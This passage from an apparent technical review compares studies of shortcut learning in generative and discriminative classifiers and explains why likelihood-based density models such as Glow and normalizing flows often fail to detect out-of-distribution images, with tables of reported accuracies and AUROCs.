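The discriminative network and MADE trained on the same data with the same optimiser. The discriminative network learned a nearly straight boundary based on the core feature, while MADE learned a distorted one that favoured the examples in which shortcut and label agreed. MADE's worst-group accuracy was lower with both small and large training sets. As the researchers added noise features, MADE's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's fell only a little. A pair of small transformers gave similar results.

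The designs differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Li, Kumar and Pathak | Kasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generative model | LDA, fitted by formula | MADE or a transformer, fitted by gradient descent |
| Discriminative model | Logistic regression without regularisation | Network with early stopping |
| Noise features | 1,024 | 2 in the main comparison, up to 64 |
| Shortcut | Exactly $+B$ or $-B$ | Varies around two values |

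The number of noise features may partly explain the conflict. With only two, a network can hardly memorise exceptions, which removes the main reason that a discriminative network would rely on a shortcut. Early stopping also prevents it from reaching the maximum-margin limit. The simulations with LDA likewise favoured the discriminative classifier when noise was weak.

Another likely cause is that MADE models the shortcut with a single Gaussian, although within one class of the Amazon data the shortcut clusters around two values. If the clusters are tight, this mismatch doubles the shortcut's influence, as it does in LDA. The transformer also used Gaussians. Diffusion and language models can represent several clusters, so the toy result may not apply to them.

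Noise seems to cause a different problem. Noise features have the same distribution in both classes, so they should cancel out of the ratio, but errors in estimating them add up. A classifier that used only a reliable shortcut would still get about 90% of ordinary test examples right. If MADE fell to chance on those examples too, it had estimated the densities badly rather than relied on the shortcut.

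Neither paper includes an experiment that combines parts of the two designs. To find out which differences matter, one could train MADE with 1,024 noise features and a few dozen examples, fit LDA to the Amazon data, or use a version of MADE that allows two clusters.

### Two rankings on the same comments

Both papers used CivilComments and ranked the methods differently, so the difference between text and images doesn't fully explain the conflict. The table compares accuracies in percent for networks trained from scratch. The results from Kasa and colleagues are for their medium-sized networks, which have about 30 million weights and are closest in size to Li, Kumar and Pathak's generative model, which has 42 million.

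| Classifier | Li, Kumar and Pathak: average | Li, Kumar and Pathak: worst group | Kasa: average | Kasa: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on labels | 90.6 | 53.3 | 91.7 | 43.3 |
| Text first, then label | 91.7 | 35.4 | 91.6 | 52.9 |
| Label first, then text (generative) | 79.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 | 27.1 |

Putting the label last was the worst option in the first study and the best in the second. Kasa and colleagues conclude that how a model produces its answer matters, since a network with the label at the end needs only one prediction. This does not hold as a general rule, because Li, Kumar and Pathak got the opposite result with nearly the same design.

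Part of the disagreement may come from how readily each model labels a comment toxic. Most comments are non-toxic, so a model can raise its average accuracy by rarely predicting toxicity, but this lowers its accuracy on groups that contain only toxic comments. Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model had an average accuracy of 88.6%, a weighted F1 score of 0.833 and a worst-group accuracy of zero, as one would expect from a model that calls every comment non-toxic. Another small model, of a different type, had the same three values. The worst-group accuracy of zero is therefore poor evidence of a demographic shortcut.

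Li, Kumar and Pathak also chose their final models by accuracy averaged over the two classes, so toxic comments counted for half the score, while Kasa and colleagues used the weighted F1 score, in which each class counts in proportion to its size. This difference could explain why the averages differ, but not the whole reversal, because each paper used the same measure for all its models. Li, Kumar and Pathak also report that their generative models did better on the worst group than discriminative models with the same average accuracy. Varying the threshold for "toxic" in every model would give a cleaner comparison.

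In a second text experiment, Kasa and colleagues used a language model to rewrite film reviews in the style of Shakespeare or of young internet users. The style matched the sentiment in up to 90% of training reviews but was unrelated to it in the test reviews. When the match in training was 90%, the worst-group accuracy was close to zero for the generative classifier, based on GPT-2, and about 27% for BERT, a discriminative encoder. The paper also reports an overall accuracy of about 90% for both, which cannot refer to the same test, because an accuracy of zero in one of four roughly equal groups limits the overall accuracy to about 75%. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-2 and BERT also differ in design and earlier training.

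So far, generative classifiers have relied less on shortcuts in several image tasks, but the generative objective does not guarantee this. Kasa and colleagues did not test images or diffusion models, so their findings do not refute the results on Waterbirds and Camelyon.

### An accurate generative classifier can still accept novel inputs

None of these experiments tested novelty detection, and good classification does not imply it. Li, Kumar and Pathak give a construction that makes this clear, although they use it to show that an accurate generative classifier need not produce good pictures. Mix each class's model with some other distribution $q(x)$:

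$$\tilde p(x \mid y) = \lambda\, p(x \mid y) + (1-\lambda)\, q(x)$$

Since $q(x)$ is the same for every class, it does not change the ranking of equally common classes. If $q$ models house numbers, the classifier is as accurate on cats and dogs as before, but it treats house numbers as ordinary inputs.

Training by likelihood barely penalizes this. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture adds at most one bit per training picture, which is negligible because a typical density model for CIFAR-10 needs more than 10,000.

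### Novel pictures with higher likelihood

Density models make this mistake in practice. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the Glow model on CIFAR-10 and measured its likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values. A lower number means a more probable picture. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46, and pictures of house numbers averaged 2.39. For a model trained on pictures of clothing, the averages were 2.96 for new clothing and 1.83 for handwritten digits.

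A detector that flagged improbable pictures would therefore flag familiar pictures before novel ones. Two other types of density model gave the same result. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and stopping training earlier would not help either, because house numbers were more probable than CIFAR-10 pictures throughout training. Pictures of a single colour were the most probable of all. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 pictures.

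Nalisnick and colleagues explain this through the spread of the pixel values. If familiar and novel pictures have the same mean $x_0$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_p$ and $\Sigma_q$, the difference in their average log-likelihood is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_p)\big]$$

Near a peak, the log-density curves downwards, so its second derivatives are negative. Novel inputs that vary less than the training data then get a higher likelihood. House numbers have about the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, which places them in the middle of the CIFAR-10 distribution. For a simplified version of Glow, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the weights are. Making pictures greyer also raised their likelihood, as the formula predicts.

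This can happen even with a perfect density model. Suppose familiar inputs have 100 independent features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel inputs have a standard deviation of 0.5. The exact log-density is on average 37.5 higher for the novel inputs. They lie near the peak, where the density is high, but this region is so small that familiar inputs almost never fall in it.

One fix is to flag inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tested a version of this on small batches of images. The method fails when the likelihoods of novel and familiar inputs overlap, as they did for CIFAR-10 images under a Glow model trained on celebrity faces. The overlap was smaller with other types of model, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the data.

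Li, Lu and colleagues add that whether a point is typical depends on what one measures. For example, the point at the centre of a many-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero has a very unusual distance from the centre (zero), but the average of its coordinates is also zero, which is normal.

### Local pixel patterns

The spread of the pixels is only part of the explanation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked at what models like Glow learn. These models, called normalizing flows, turn a picture into Gaussian noise through a series of reversible steps. A typical step keeps half of the pixels, $x_a$, and changes the other half, $x_b$:

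$$x_b \;\to\; \big(x_b + t(x_a)\big) \odot e^{s(x_a)}$$

Here $t$ and $s$ are the outputs of a small network. The likelihood has a term that increases with $s$, but a large $s$ also magnifies the result, which can make it improbable as Gaussian noise. The result can stay small despite a large $s$ if $-t(x_a)$ predicts $x_b$ well. Training therefore teaches the model to predict pixels from other pixels.

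Many steps in a flow split the pixels into two halves in a checkerboard pattern, so a pixel's neighbours are in the other half and are usually enough to predict it. This works for almost any picture with smooth areas. A flow trained only on images of clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits just as well.

When the pixels were divided differently, a flow trained on clothing used a second method to reconstruct one half of a digit from the other. This should have been impossible, but an earlier step had encoded information about the first half in the second, and a later step decoded it.

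The model thus has to account for every pixel, but it can do so largely without representing what the picture shows. This resembles a classifier's reliance on an easy feature, although the easy feature here is a real property of the training pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues also showed that flows can separate two sets of pictures when trained explicitly to do so, but ordinary likelihood training does not produce this separation.

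Flows detected novel inputs better when the researchers narrowed the small networks inside each step, which made it harder to pass hidden information along. Detection also improved when they trained the flows on features from another network instead of on pixels. Other methods try to cancel out the generic part of the likelihood. One divides the likelihood by that of a separate background model, and another corrects for how complex the picture is.

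### Better density models that detect no better

One might hope that better models would solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues tested this in 2025 in three ways.

They fitted one Gaussian per class to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, the density model behind the Mahalanobis score. Then they gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. The model fitted the familiar features progressively worse, but detection on ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. This may not hold for other novel inputs, since the estimated covariance matrix probably helped the Mahalanobis score on kidney tissue.

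In their second test, they trained flows of different sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 pictures. The flows that fit the faces worst detected poorly, but beyond a certain point, flows with a better fit had a lower AUROC.

The third test used a modern diffusion model trained on ImageNet, with its denoising error as the novelty score. This score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. The model often denoised textures accurately even though it had not trained on them, so their error was not unusually high.

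The theoretical reason is that a detector needs to compare two probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{novel} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{novel})}{p(x)}$$

and a model of familiar inputs supplies only the denominator. In an example from the paper, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and novel ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The exact density flags inputs far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly places the familiar inputs far to the left ranks every input by how far right it lies, and its AUROC is 0.921. It is a terrible description of the familiar inputs but happens to look in the right direction.

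Modeling inputs at the wrong level of detail causes a similar problem. Suppose dogs and cats are equally common in the training set, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. A model that captures the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than it gives a typical cat. This difference is useless for detecting that an airplane is novel.

These arguments rule out a general guarantee that a model's likelihood will detect novel inputs. It can still detect them when they differ from familiar inputs in ways that lead the model to assign them low probability.

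### Filling in hidden patches

A classifier can also be pretrained to model the whole input, then used with an ordinary feature-based score to detect novel inputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue for this approach in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* on the grounds that classifiers learn shortcuts. Their method, MOOD, first trains a vision transformer to fill in hidden patches of pictures. They reason that the network cannot depend on ears alone if an ear may be hidden. MOOD then trains the network on the labels of ImageNet-21K and of the familiar classes, and uses the Mahalanobis score to detect novel inputs.

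The average AUROCs, in percent, compare three ways of starting the training. MoCov3 is a contrastive method.

| Familiar classes | Labels | MoCov3 | Hidden patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5 | 93.6 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 75.8 | 97.0 |
| 30 ImageNet classes | 98.8 | 86.0 | 98.9 |

Filling in patches helped considerably on CIFAR-100, but made almost no difference on the ImageNet classes. A second experiment shows how much the labels contributed. It lists the AUROC after different combinations of training stages. (The averages here are recalculated from the individual results, since three of the printed ones do not match them.)

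| Training after filling in patches | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 30 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet-21K labels | 93.1 | 78.2 | 98.5 |
| Labels of the familiar classes | 97.0 | 89.6 | 93.7 |
| Both | 99.7 | 97.0 | 98.9 |

Without any labels, detection on the ImageNet classes was at chance. Detection therefore depended mostly on training to separate classes, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such training causes the problem. The result fits better with the idea that varied features and labels complement each other.

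The last stage can also help when there are no classes to separate. In another experiment, the familiar set contained a single ImageNet class, and the researchers softened the labels slightly to keep the loss above zero and the weights changing. This raised the AUROC from 75.2% to 92.0%.

Another difficulty is that ImageNet-21K probably contains many of the supposedly novel classes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) raise this concern about their own earlier method in a follow-up, *MOODv2*, and choose new test sets that they say rule out any overlap. That claim seems too strong for iNaturalist, which consists of photographs of plants and animals.

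The follow-up reports much larger differences. With ImageNet as the familiar set and a score that combines features and logits, the AUROC was 95.7% for BEiT, a network trained to fill in missing patches. It was 77.7% for a network trained on labels, 72.1% for MoCov3 and 61.3% for DINOv2. On CIFAR-10, all four scored above 99.6%. Simple scores did almost as well as complicated ones with BEiT, but the choice of score mattered more for the other networks.

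The researchers support their explanation with examples in which the network reconstructs ImageNet photographs well but gives textures the lighting of natural scenes. The diffusion model of Li, Lu and colleagues often restored textures accurately, so models trained on whole pictures do not always reconstruct novel pictures poorly.

The low score for DINOv2 is hard to reconcile with other results. In the comparison of 14 networks by Li, Lu and colleagues, the largest DINOv2 model was among the best detectors, including on Textures and iNaturalist, and frozen DINOv2 features worked well as a filter for unrelated pictures. The two studies used different scores and test sets, and perhaps different versions of the model, so the gap between BEiT and DINOv2 may not come from the pretraining task alone. A fair test would use the same pictures and the same training on labels for every network, and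 vary only the pretraining task.
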